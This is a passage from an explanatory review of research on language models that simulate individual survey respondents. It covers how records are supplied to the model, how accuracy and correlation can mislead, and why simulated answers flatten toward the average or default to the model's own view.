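# Why simulated individuals turn into caricatures or generic model answers on unfamiliar questions

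## How a language model is made to answer as one particular person

A simulated individual is a language model set up to answer questions as one particular real person would. Most studies use the term "digital twin", and a few use "surrogate". The model works from a record, which is everything it receives about the person, such as survey answers, an interview transcript, old messages or essays. Market researchers and social scientists hope to ask these simulations new questions instead of going back to the people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) also mentions more personal uses, such as software that negotiates or dates on someone's behalf.

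An older and simpler practice is to give a model a few demographic facts (female, 52, Republican, lives in Ohio) and treat its output as the opinion of people of that kind. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) distinguish this from simulating individuals, because a researcher can combine individual answers into any group afterwards but cannot split a group's answer into individual ones. Simulating an individual is harder because the model has to answer as this particular woman would, even where she differs from others like her. It also has to do so on questions she has never answered, since her existing answers can be looked up. On these new questions, the output often reflects the average respondent, her social group, an exaggerated version of her, or the model itself instead.

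### Base models and assistants

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of writing. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues documents and has not been trained to follow instructions, so anyone who wants it to speak as a given person has to write the opening of a document in which that person speaks next. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) does this with Reddit threads. The prompt (the text given to the model) contains no instructions, only the thread's title, the posts so far, each preceded by its author's user name, and then the target user's name and a colon. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) prompted base models for survey opinions in a similar way, using a dialogue between an interviewer and a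 participant in which an earlier turn reveals the participant's politics, income or religion.

Public chatbots are assistant-tuned models, which means their developers have trained a base model further to follow instructions and be helpful. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) discusses the view that this training picks out a single character, the Assistant, from the many voices a base model can produce. That character may not be wholly new. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that pushing two base models' internal activity along the direction that marks the Assistant in a tuned model shifted their completions towards the perspective of helpful types of people.

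Researchers can simply tell an assistant-tuned model to answer as a particular person. Grief-Albert and colleagues hypothesize that the model may then simulate an Assistant playing that person, losing some variety as a result. They also give a simpler possible explanation, that the extra training merely makes outputs less random. Whatever the mechanism, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the claim in its title. Researchers often have little choice but to use assistant-tuned models, however, because the developers of the strongest models do not release the base versions. The large studies of simulated individuals have mostly used assistant-tuned models.

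### Getting the record into the model

The most common method, and the crudest, is to paste a person's whole record into the prompt and add the new question. Peng and colleagues did this with about 128,000 characters per person, roughly the length of a short book. The preprint of *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the dataset they used, includes the instruction given to the model. The instruction is to answer the new question as if it were the individual in the profile and to "remain consistent with the persona's previous answers and stated characteristics". This is harmless when an earlier answer settles the new question, but otherwise it may push the model to rely more on whatever traits the record happens to state.

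Most such prompts also require an answer. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) pose up to four survey questions at a time, and the model must repeat one of the listed options or give a number within the allowed range, even if nothing in the record supports an answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), in which the record is a text the person wrote, allows the model to return "NA" if the text is too short or uninformative for the question.

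Researchers can give the model the raw record or condense it first. Condensing usually lowers accuracy slightly. When Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, replaced the full survey text with a summary, accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points, and Park and colleagues lost 0.7 points when they reduced interviews to bullet points. When using the full record, Kinzinger and Hartmann also got better accuracy from raw questions and answers than from a written portrait in all three of their models. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) tests an intermediate approach that sorts the answers into a person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences.

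The second method is retrieval, in which the model receives only the parts of the record that resemble the question. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, start from 34 background facts and a written profile, then add the past answers closest to the new questions. They measure closeness either by counting shared words or by turning each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for questions that have similar meanings. The second measure can match a question about surveillance with an answer about privacy even if they share no words. Both measures return the closest answers available, which may have little to do with the question when its topic is far from anything in the record.

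The remaining method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples, which may come from the person. *Beyond Profile* (2025) turns one author's essays into multiple-choice questions, question-and-answer pairs and exercises in rewriting sentences in the author's style. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) describes a lighter variant, which trains a small add-on for each user and leaves the main model unchanged. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) recounts an early case, a version of GPT-3 trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his real answer from among the model's answers, they succeeded only 51 percent of the time.

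Fine-tuning can also mean training a model on people other than the one it will simulate. Park and colleagues trained a model on other participants' records, each paired with that participant's answers to the test questions. Such a model learns how records and answers go together in general. Because it was trained on the test questions, its success on them is weak evidence of how well it would do on questions nobody in the training data has answered.

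### What goes into a record

Much of this research uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset. To build it, Toubia and colleagues recruited a sample of Americans through the online panel Prolific, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and surveyed them in four waves starting in late January 2025. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first wave, 2,058 finished all four, which took them nearly two and a half hours on average.

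The first three waves contain 500 questions. Of these, 279 are about personality, such as whether the respondent "worries a lot" or "is talkative". Another 85 test cognitive abilities, and 34 measure economic preferences, such as how much of a sum of money the respondent would pass to a stranger. There are 14 demographic questions, including one on political party and one on ideology. The rest are 48 questions from classic experiments on judgement and 40 decisions about buying products at given prices.

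Toubia and colleagues kept those 88 questions out of the record and used them as the test. In the fourth wave, they asked the same people the same 88 questions again, two to four weeks after the first time. This retest is needed because people do not always give the same answer twice. The two sets of answers matched at 81.72 percent on the accuracy measure explained below, and a simulation cannot reasonably be expected to do much better. Peng and colleagues later ran 19 new studies with the same panel. They gave the simulations the complete earlier record and tested them on questions from outside the original survey.

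Other studies use very different records. Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults aloud for about two hours each, on topics ranging from their life stories to their views on race and policing, and combined the transcripts with survey answers. Jia and colleagues use a long-running panel of Dutch households. Kinzinger and Hartmann use its German counterpart, with 949 usable answers per person, none collected for simulation. *TwinVoice* (2025) uses, among other records, a person's messaging history, with each reply printed below the message that prompted it. Such a record reveals a lot about a person's tone but may contain hardly any opinions.

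### Mean, spread and correlation

An item is one question or measured outcome that both the person and the simulation respond to. The item mean is the average answer real people give, and a person's deviation is how far their answer lies from that mean. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared deviation, measures how widely the answers spread. In the Twin-2K-500 sample, extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5 has a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 0.93. Agreeableness has a mean of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 0.69, so guessing the mean for everyone typically produces smaller errors for agreeableness than for extraversion.

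Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The calculation for one item multiplies each real person's deviation from the real average by their simulation's deviation from the simulated average, averages these products over all the people, and divides by both standard deviations. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. For comparison, in the same sample, enjoyment of hard thinking correlates with openness at 0.62, and age correlates with having a clear idea of oneself at 0.33.

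To measure accuracy for numerical answers, Toubia and colleagues divide the distance between the real and simulated answers by the length of the scale, then subtract the result from one. A simulated 6 against a real 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The measure is intuitive but can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose five people answer an item on a scale from 0 to 100 with 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and three models simulate them.

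| Simulated answers | Accuracy | Correlation | Spread, relative to the people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.94 | 1 | 2 |

The model in the top row gives the same answer for everyone, so its correlation is strictly undefined, though Kinzinger and Hartmann count such cases as zero. The model in the bottom row has the same accuracy, but it puts everyone in the right order and doubles every difference between them. The middle row shows flattening, in which simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, and perfect correlation does not reveal it. Peng and colleagues therefore report accuracy, correlation and the ratio of standard deviations side by side. For the same reason, the 72 percent accuracy from the first tests on Twin-2K-500 means little unless it is compared with the score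 of a constant answer.

Correlations can also mislead when studies compute them differently. Peng and colleagues correlate across people for each item, whereas Park and colleagues, as Peng and colleagues point out, had correlated across questions within each person. The second method gives a higher figure almost automatically because some statements are popular with nearly everyone. A model that captures only this shared popularity will still track how any given person's answers vary from question to question.

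### One woman and the street cameras

An invented example illustrates the possible errors. A woman's record shows that she strongly distrusts government. She doubts what officials say and dislikes the state holding information about her, but nothing in the record concerns cameras. The new question is whether she would accept cameras in her street if the footage were deleted after two days, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly). Her real answer is 60. Perhaps the deletion rule removes most of what she objects to, or there have been burglaries nearby, but the record doesn't show which.

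| Where the answer comes from | Answer | Distance from hers |
|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | 60 | – |
| The average of the population | 50 | 10 |
| The average of her group | 40 | 20 |
| The model's default | 70 | 10 |
| A caricature of her | 5 | 55 |

A simulation that answers 50 has fallen back to the item mean. One that answers 40 is stereotyping. It has inferred what sort of person she is, say from her party and region, and gives the answer typical of that sort. An answer of 70 is the default voice, the view the model gives when it has no person to simulate. Researchers can reveal this view with an empty persona, a control run that keeps the instructions but leaves out all information about the person. An answer of 5 is a caricature. It starts from something true and particular about her, the distrust, but takes it further than she would and ignores the two-day limit. In a written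 reply, the simulation could express any of these positions in her own turns of phrase.

The average answer of 50 and the default answer of 70 both miss her real answer of 60 by ten points, so both score 0.90, though neither contains any information about her. A model that split the difference between them would match her answer exactly. Closeness on one question therefore doesn't show that the model is simulating the person faithfully. If the prompt instead contained the record of her neighbour, whose real answer is 20, a model that had fallen back to the average would still return 50, and one that gave its default answer would still return 70. Testing several people on several items is necessary to see whether the simulated answer changes with the record, in the right direction and by the right amount.

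## What makes a question unfamiliar to a simulated person

A question is unfamiliar to a simulated individual when the record doesn't contain the answer or a closely similar one from which it follows. Unfamiliarity comes in degrees. Suppose the record of the woman who distrusts government did include one answer about cameras, on how willing she is to accept them in her street. New questions could then differ from that one slightly or a great deal.

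| Distance from the record | New question |
|---|---|
| Reworded repeat | Would she object to cameras in her street? |
| New item on a recorded topic | Does she think cameras prevent burglaries? |
| Changed situation within the topic | Would she accept the cameras if the police deleted the footage after two days? |
| New domain | Should the town allow taller apartment buildings? |

Answering a reworded version of an earlier question takes little more than copying the earlier answer, since people mostly answer the same way again. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gives an idea of how much is lost when a model has no such answer to copy. It uses Twin-2K-500 to isolate the part of people's deviations that is specific to one person on one question. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of this part, while GPT-4.1-mini, without that answer, recovered 10 percent.

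Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested models on new questions about topics that a respondent's known answers already covered. They gave the models five background facts about each respondent to a Taiwanese election survey and 28 of that person's answers, then asked for predictions of 14 others. Each of the 14 questions was related to at least one of the 28. For instance, a model predicting someone's position between independence and unification could draw on their answers about national identity and about how fast either should happen. The best model predicted the exact answer 52.1 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 46.6 percent, and a random forest (a conventional statistical model that combines many decision trees) trained on other respondents scored 58.3 percent.

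New domains are harder to identify than the table suggests. *Beyond Demographics* (2024) measures the distance between topics by how strongly real people's opinions on them correlate. Giving a model one person's opinion on one topic brought its answers closer to that person's on nearby topics, but not on distant ones. *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) built profiles only from people's posts about artificial intelligence, yet they still worked well for comments about online shopping and healthcare, with 50 comments tested in each field. This is only an apparent counterexample, because the task was always to predict concerns about privacy, so the subject that mattered had hardly changed.

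*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma et al., 2026) grades distance in a similar way for behaviour. Each of its 591 participants completed games and choice tasks from two of four categories. The study fine-tuned a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. Those choices improved the predictions even when the two tasks came from different categories, such as gambling and sharing money.

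### New to the record or new to the model

A question can be missing from the record and still be very familiar to the model, because its training text may include the question, the published results and years of argument about the subject. The model can then predict fairly well how people usually answer, even though nothing in the record shows how this woman would. Conversely, a policy that a government announced last week is new to the model, but the woman's answer may be easy to infer if she has commented on a nearly identical proposal.

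The difference matters because a simulation can do well on questions outside the record by reproducing published averages. Ku and colleagues conflate the two when they present their withheld items as a test of whether models can generalize beyond their training data. Leaving an answer out of the prompt does not remove Taiwanese party politics from what the model has read. Testing a model on questions that are new to it requires questions that no published study contains. Researchers who fine-tune a model at least control the last stage of its training, and Asano and colleagues separately tested tasks that they had withheld from that stage.

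### HugAgent's two tasks

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) used the same people to test both changed situations and new domains in *HugAgent*. They recruited more than 120 participants and kept 54 after excluding interviews that were too short, too repetitive or mostly complaints about the task. The participants filled in questionnaires, and a chatbot interviewed them about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (whether to allow taller apartment buildings in their neighbourhoods). This produced 1,742 test items.

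In 356 of these, the model has to infer what the person currently believes. It reads part of the interview and decides what effect the person thinks one thing has on another, such as whether more reliable technology would raise or lower support for cameras. The score is the share of correct choices, and random guessing gets 51.89 percent.

The other 1,386 items concern how a belief shifts under a new condition. Participants first rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10. They then read a scenario, such as one in which footage is kept for only two days, and rated their support again. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much reasons such as privacy or freedom mattered to them. The model must predict these later ratings. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale.

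This tolerance is generous, since a prediction of 3 on the five-point scale counts as correct for everyone except people who answered 1 or 5. GPT-4o scored 63.11 percent under this rule, but only 24.71 percent of its predictions matched exactly. The score also does not measure the shift in support, because a model that predicts no change for anyone will be counted as correct for everyone who moved by two points or less.

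Li and colleagues therefore also report directional accuracy, which combines two measures. The first is how often the model correctly predicts whether a person's answer changed. The second is how often the real and predicted answers moved in the same direction, counting only cases where both changed. The combined score gives the first measure a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.7. In healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether an answer changed 49.36 percent of the time and about the direction 88.89 percent of the time, for a combined score of 77.03. When participants retook the test two weeks later, they scored 80.00 and 96.67 percent on the same measures. The models' main weakness was thus recognizing when a new condition would change someone's mind, and Li and colleagues describe them as averse to change.

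Across 15 systems, accuracy ranged from about 70 to 78 percent on present beliefs and from 52 to 69 percent on shifts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on shifts, with 68.61 percent. The retest scores were 84.84 percent for beliefs and 85.66 percent for shifts. Always giving the most common answer scored 65.77 percent on beliefs and 58.18 percent on shifts, so several models were hardly better than that on shifts.

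### Changing the topic or the person

Li and colleagues swapped the interviews to see what information the models used from them. In one version, the model received the right person's interview on the wrong topic. In another, it received someone else's interview on the right topic. A further control gave it only background facts such as age, income and occupation. They ran all these tests with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

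| What the model received | GPT-4o, beliefs | GPT-4o, shifts | Qwen, beliefs | Qwen, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own interview, same topic | 74.66 | 63.11 | 77.17 | 58.96 |
| Own interview, different topic | 58.56 | 44.64 | 55.76 | 33.13 |
| Another person's interview, same topic | 54.45 | 39.30 | 60.44 | 38.16 |
| Background facts only | 58.49 | 39.83 | 50.92 | 32.12 |

GPT-4o scored no higher on beliefs when given an interview on a different topic than when given background facts alone, and about five points higher on shifts. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored higher than all of these results.

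The results behind the average for beliefs varied widely between topics. An interview about cameras raised GPT-4o's accuracy on zoning from 53.49 to 65.41 percent. But an interview about healthcare lowered its accuracy on cameras from 66.07 to 58.52 percent, and one about zoning lowered its accuracy on healthcare from 55.93 to 51.75 percent. In some cases, then, interviews on one topic seem to have misled the model about another.

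Li and colleagues conclude that the models match topics rather than reason from an understanding of the person. The models do use the interviews, because accuracy falls without them, and what they use is specific to the person, because another participant's interview is a poor substitute. But a model that had inferred someone's underlying values from an interview should be able to apply them to another topic, and the models mostly failed to do this. Li and colleagues think it more likely that the models find passages related to the question and answer in line with them. Qwen's results fit this explanation especially well, since a stranger's interview on the right topic helped it more than the person's own interview on the wrong one. The reverse was true for GPT-4o.

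Going from five question-and-answer pairs to the full interview raised accuracy on beliefs by 5.2 points, though with wide uncertainty, and changed accuracy on shifts by less than one point. Predicting how someone will respond to a new condition, such as a two-day limit, seems to depend on a few revealing remarks, which many participants made early. In a test with 23 participants on the topic of cameras, Li and colleagues kept the first seven pairs and replaced the rest with small talk about the weather, and accuracy held up. When they removed those seven pairs and kept the rest, accuracy fell by a large amount. In two of the three topics, longer interviews also made the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

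### How far the topic-matching explanation holds

The failure to transfer may also occur because someone's views on apartment buildings reveal little about their views on healthcare, however well a model interprets them. HugAgent has no baseline for how predictable the second set of views is, such as the predictions of a close friend or of a statistical model trained on other participants, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the models' shortcomings.

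Li and colleagues argue that a person's known views contain the information needed to predict their answers on a new topic, and they describe one participant in detail. This person opposes cheaper apartments out of fear of crime, favours police cameras because they prevent crime, and rejects redistribution in both housing and healthcare. A careful reader could use these views on one topic to predict the person's views on another. But the participant also wants as little government as possible in housing and healthcare while making an exception for police cameras, so a model that applied the distrust of government to cameras would predict the wrong answer.

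They also tested GPT-4o separately on four participants, and interviews on other topics often helped a great deal. For one participant, accuracy on shifts rose from 8.33 percent with background facts to 54.58 percent with the interviews. For another it rose from 39.02 to 83.90 percent, and for a third it stayed at 30 percent. Li and colleagues call these participants representative, but the gains are far larger than in the full sample, and four people are too few to settle how much such interviews help.

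The belief items may exaggerate how much an interview on the same topic helps. A language model extracted them from the interviews, with instructions to prefer questions that could not be answered without the context of the conversation. This gave interviews on the same topic an advantage.

The study has other limits. All its data are self-reports, and people may simplify or rationalize their reasons when a chatbot keeps asking for them. The three topics are all contested public policies, so the results may not carry over to topics like shopping or friendships. The retest baseline comes from only 13 people. For beliefs, its 95 percent interval runs from 80.00 to 89.68, which slightly overlaps GPT-4o's interval of 69.0 to 80.3. For shifts, the gap is clear, since GPT-4o's interval ends at 68.1 and the retest interval begins at 80.91. The test with interviews on other topics used only two models,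 both from 2024 and far behind current ones. It is good evidence that such interviews helped those models little, but weaker evidence about why.

### Attitudes that go together across topics

Ma and Powell, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, supply the kind of baseline HugAgent lacks. They had 376 American adults rate their agreement with 64 statements on a wide range of social questions. Ratings of some statements with no obvious connection were closely related. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritize climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58.

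Ma and Powell first tested whether GPT-4o could reproduce such links. They gave it an answer to one statement, had it predict the answer to another, and repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible answer. The correlations in its predictions correlated at 0.80 with those among the participants. For pairs with dissimilar meanings, as measured by the lists of numbers also used in retrieval, the figure was 0.77. GPT-4o had evidently learned a good deal about which attitudes go together, beyond which statements are similar in meaning.

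GPT-4o also made the correlations far too strong. Real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while most of GPT-4o's were near −1 or 1. Part of this probably comes from the method, because a best guess based on a single answer closely follows that answer, even if real people's responses vary widely around the guess.

The next test was to predict individual participants' answers. Given a person's answers to the eight statements most similar to the target, GPT-4o chose exactly the right one of five options 45.2 percent of the time. With eight dissimilar statements, its accuracy was 41.9 percent. Chance was 29.4 percent. Random forests trained on the participants' data reached 49.6 and 45.5 percent from the same answers. GPT-4o was therefore about four points below the forests in both cases, and most of its loss in accuracy with dissimilar statements occurred because they were less informative.

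For 14 of the 64 targets, the forests did better with the dissimilar statements than with the similar ones. GPT-4o did too, at 42.2 percent versus 40.8 percent. A model that just copied the answer to the most similar statement would have done worse here.

This rules out topic matching as a general account of what language models can do, but it does not contradict the HugAgent results. For each target, Ma and Powell chose the dissimilar statements that correlated most strongly with it among their participants. A real record isn't selected this way, and the models in HugAgent had to use whatever the person had said about the other topic. Many of Ma and Powell's statements also express the views of familiar political camps. A model can predict someone's views on guns from their views on climate by inferring that they are liberal, which works as long as they are a typical liberal. This would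 not help with the participant who distrusts government but likes police cameras.

### Questions that nobody has answered

Earlier work shows why it helps to separate what is new to the record from what is new to the model. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. Their data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, with all answers reduced to two options. They used a small language model, Alpaca-7B, to turn the text of each question into a list of numbers, rather than prompting a model to play a person. Another network learned similar lists for every respondent and every year from the survey answers.

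Accuracy here is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen positive answer above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The system scored 0.868 when individual answers were missing and 0.862 when a question was missing for a whole year. It scored 0.701 when the training data contained no answers to a question.

The person's own answer is missing in all three cases, but the cases differ in whether the system has learned from other people's answers to the same question. Answers to related questions mattered much less. When Kim and Lee removed the 50 questions most closely correlated with a target from the training data, accuracy on questions missing for a year fell only slightly. A system trained on other people's answers can therefore still predict a person's answer when their record contains nothing very close to the question. The models in HugAgent had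 no such training, which may be one reason they depended so heavily on interviews about the right topic.

However, much of this accuracy has little to do with individuals. When Kim and Lee shuffled the lists of numbers that represented the respondents, so that the system used the wrong person's list, accuracy on questions missing for a year fell from 0.857 to 0.720. The system could still score 0.720 largely because it had learned which answers are popular. That score is slightly higher than the full system's score on questions nobody had answered.

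On those questions, even the average was hard to predict. The predicted share of people giving the positive answer was within five percentage points of the real share only 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.9 percent when only individual answers were missing. Larger models may well do better, since Alpaca-7B clearly beat the smaller RoBERTa-large (0.573). GPT-4o, prompted with a person's answers to the ten most closely correlated questions, predicted 70.3 percent of individual answers correctly on this task, compared with 67.2 percent for Kim and Lee's system. But the survey's questions have been public for years, so they were probably not new to GPT-4o in the way they were new to the trained network.

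## Falling back to the average answer

A model that can predict how people usually answer a question, but not how a particular person would, may fall back on the usual answer. If it does this for everyone it simulates, their answers will be too similar. This flattening is visible only when many simulated people answer the same question.

When answers are strongly flattened, accuracy barely depends on whether they put people in the right order. In another invented example, three neighbours rate how willing they are to accept cameras in their street, from 0 to 100. Two models simulate them, and the last row gives everyone the average.

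| | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Third neighbour | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 80 | 60 | 40 | – | – |
| Simulation A | 62 | 60 | 58 | 88.0% | +1 |
| Simulation B | 58 | 60 | 62 | 85.3% | −1 |
| The average for everyone | 60 | 60 | 60 | 86.7% | none |

Simulation A misses by 18, 0 and 18 points, or 12 on average, and puts the neighbours in the right order. Simulation B misses by 22, 0 and 22 points, or 14.7 on average, and reverses the order. The correlation flips from +1 to −1, yet accuracy falls by less than three points. Both simulations stay so close to 60 that nearly all the error comes from the distance between the real neighbours and their average. Predicting the average for everyone would score between the two.

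The simulated neighbours differ from each other a tenth as much as the real ones do. If a town council used either simulation to estimate how many residents would rate the cameras above 70, its estimate would be zero, although one in three of the real neighbours does.

### The Columbia mega-study

The largest test of simulated individuals so far is by Peng and colleagues, a team based mainly at Columbia University, and appeared in *Science Advances* in September 2026. It consists of 19 studies with 164 outcomes, which the team registered publicly in advance. The 1,784 participants, all members of the Twin-2K-500 panel, answered questions on topics including hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, given each participant's earlier record. Many of the materials were new, whereas earlier tests had relied on well-known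 surveys and experiments that might have been in the model's training data.

To measure what the record contributed, Peng and colleagues also ran the simulations with only 14 demographic facts about each person and with an empty persona. They compared all of these with answers picked at random from each scale.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
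| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629, so most of the 0.748 requires no knowledge of people. With an empty persona, the model scores 0.105 higher than random answers. Adding the person's answers to more than 500 questions raises the score by only another 0.014, and the model is not significantly more accurate with the full record than with the 14 demographic facts.

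The benefit of the record is clearer in the correlations. With the full record, simulated and real answers correlated positively on 157 of the 164 outcomes, and significantly on 97. The average correlation of 0.197 is still low, about the same as that between people's height and intelligence. The empty persona's correlation is above zero only because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

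One outcome, a rating of how much participants felt a lack of control, closely resembles the example of the three neighbours. With demographic facts alone, the correlation was 0.105 and accuracy was 0.892. With the full record, the correlation rose to 0.555, but accuracy rose only to 0.907. The model had become much better at telling who felt less in control, but this improvement is hard to see from accuracy alone.

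The simulated answers had a smaller standard deviation than the real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The simulated mean also differed from the real mean by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. A model that falls back to the average answer is therefore using its own estimate of that average, which may be off.

Peng and colleagues explain the flattening by analogy with Bayesian updating, in which someone starts from a general expectation and revises it as evidence comes in. On this view, the model starts from the answer it would give about anybody, and the record moves that answer too little. As evidence, they report that answers based on full records differed by an average of 0.175 from the empty persona's answers, but 0.252 from the real people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

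This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Real answers vary widely and partly at random, so even a good predictor's answers will often be closer to a constant than to the real ones. Simulation A, which ranks the neighbours perfectly, is on average 1.3 points from the constant 60 and 12 points from the real answers. The low correlations are better evidence, but they could also be low just because people are hard to predict.

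### How much of a person is predictable

Ahn, Mao and Lee tested that explanation in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by splitting people's deviations from the item mean into parts. In the earlier camera example, the item mean is 50 and the woman answers 60, so her deviation is +10.

Part of the deviation would recur if she answered again a month later. Ahn, Mao and Lee call this the stable signal. The rest is noise, which may come from her mood, a careless click or an opinion she doesn't hold firmly, and no record could help a model predict it. Measuring how much of the deviation is stable requires a second answer, which the retest in Twin-2K-500 provides. Noise on one occasion is unrelated to noise on the other, so the two sets of deviations correlate only because of the stable signal. Their correlation was 0.612. Under the model's assumptions, this is also the stable share of the variance, which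 leaves 38.8 percent as noise.

The stable signal has two components. Some people give higher answers than others to almost everything, a tendency the study calls the person signal. The rest is the person-by-item signal, which is specific to one person on one question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but dislikes cilantro. With invented numbers, the woman's answer might break down as follows:

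| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Item mean | 50 |
| Her tendency to answer high on everything | +1 |
| Her particular view of these cameras | +6 |
| Noise on the day | +3 |
| Her answer | 60 |

In the real data, the person signal made up 6.4 percent of the variance in deviations and the person-by-item signal 54.8 percent. A model of these people therefore has to predict how each of them responds to each question, because whether they are generally agreeable or negative accounts for little of the variance.

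GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the small person signal and about a tenth of the large person-by-item signal. Noise therefore explains only some of the low correlations, since most of what the model missed was stable in people's answers a month later. Some of that stability could come from participants remembering their earlier answers rather than holding lasting opinions, and the retest cannot distinguish the two.

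The model's success depended on the question. Ten of the 49 items asked whether participants supported particular policies, and on these the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of person-by-item signal. The record contains each person's party and ideology, which help predict policy views. On 29 items unrelated to the policy questions, the model recovered only 0.4 of 49.7 points. People were nearly as consistent on those items, but the simulations captured almost none of the differences between them.

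To test whether the records contain too little information about such items, Ahn, Mao and Lee trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, on the same records and other participants' answers to each item. It explained 15.35 percent of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28 percent for the language model. In the mega-study, the figures were 9.00 and 4.44 percent. The records therefore contain more usable information than the language models extracted, although only the regression could learn from other people's answers how each trait relates to each item.

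### A score that ignores popular answers

These percentages are values of de-meaned R², which measures how well a model predicts people's deviations. For person p and item i, let z be the real answer, ẑ the simulated answer and m the item mean among real people, with all answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The deviations are

d(p,i) = z(p,i) − m(i) and d̂(p,i) = ẑ(p,i) − m(i),

and de-meaned R² is the square of the correlation between d and d̂ across all pairs of people and items. Because of the subtraction, a model that predicts the item mean for everyone has deviations of zero and gets no credit.

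The calculation subtracts the real item mean from the simulated answers too, so a model's score also falls if its means are wrong by different amounts on different items. When Ahn, Mao and Lee subtracted the model's own item means instead, its score in the mega-study rose only from 4.44 to 5.70 percent, so errors in the means explain little of the poor result.

The measure ignores the spread of the simulated answers and the sign of the correlation, so researchers still need to report both. Simulation A gets a perfect score although its differences are ten times too small. Simulation B also gets a perfect score, because squaring its correlation of −1 gives 1. In the mega-study, the correlation was positive on nearly all outcomes.

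When Ahn, Mao and Lee reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, de-meaned R² fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent in 10,000 attempts. The simulations had therefore picked up some real information about individuals, but very little.

The same study also used four datasets to compare simulations with an item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same item. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments, 170 used to fine-tune the model and 40 to test it. The election survey contributes only four items.

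| Dataset and model | Simulation's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² | Spread relative to the people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% | 0.58 |
| 2016 US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% | 0.99 |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% | 0.49 |

The baseline scored higher in all four, even though it always guesses the mean, and always guessing the median usually gives smaller absolute errors. The accuracy rules differ between datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

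The baseline can't replace simulations for questions nobody has answered, because it requires real answers to the same question. A model that estimates the average response to a new question well is therefore useful. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1's averages correlated at 0.774 with the real ones across items and differed from them by 8.6 points on average. But given the baseline, an accuracy of 75.80 is not evidence that a model has captured anything individual.

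Few researchers have made this comparison. Ahn, Mao and Lee reviewed 52 empirical papers that advocate simulating people with language models. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six included the item-mean baseline.

### Accuracy relative to a retest

Two of the best-known results in the field are ratios of the simulations' accuracy to the participants' own accuracy when retested. In an earlier version of their study, Park and colleagues reported that simulations reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues found a ratio of 88 percent for Twin-2K-500. Dividing by the retest score raises any score, including the score from predicting the same answer for everyone.

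Ahn, Mao and Lee reconstructed the original Twin-2K-500 evaluation and obtained 81.63 for the retest and 72.65 for the simulations, or 89.0 percent of the retest score. The item mean, which treats everyone alike, reached 75.56, or 92.6 percent, which makes the simulations' ratio less impressive.

The result is different on the General Social Survey. In the revised version of their study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 survey questions, Park and colleagues report the score of a constant answer alongside the other scores. They count a prediction as correct only if it exactly matches the participant's choice.

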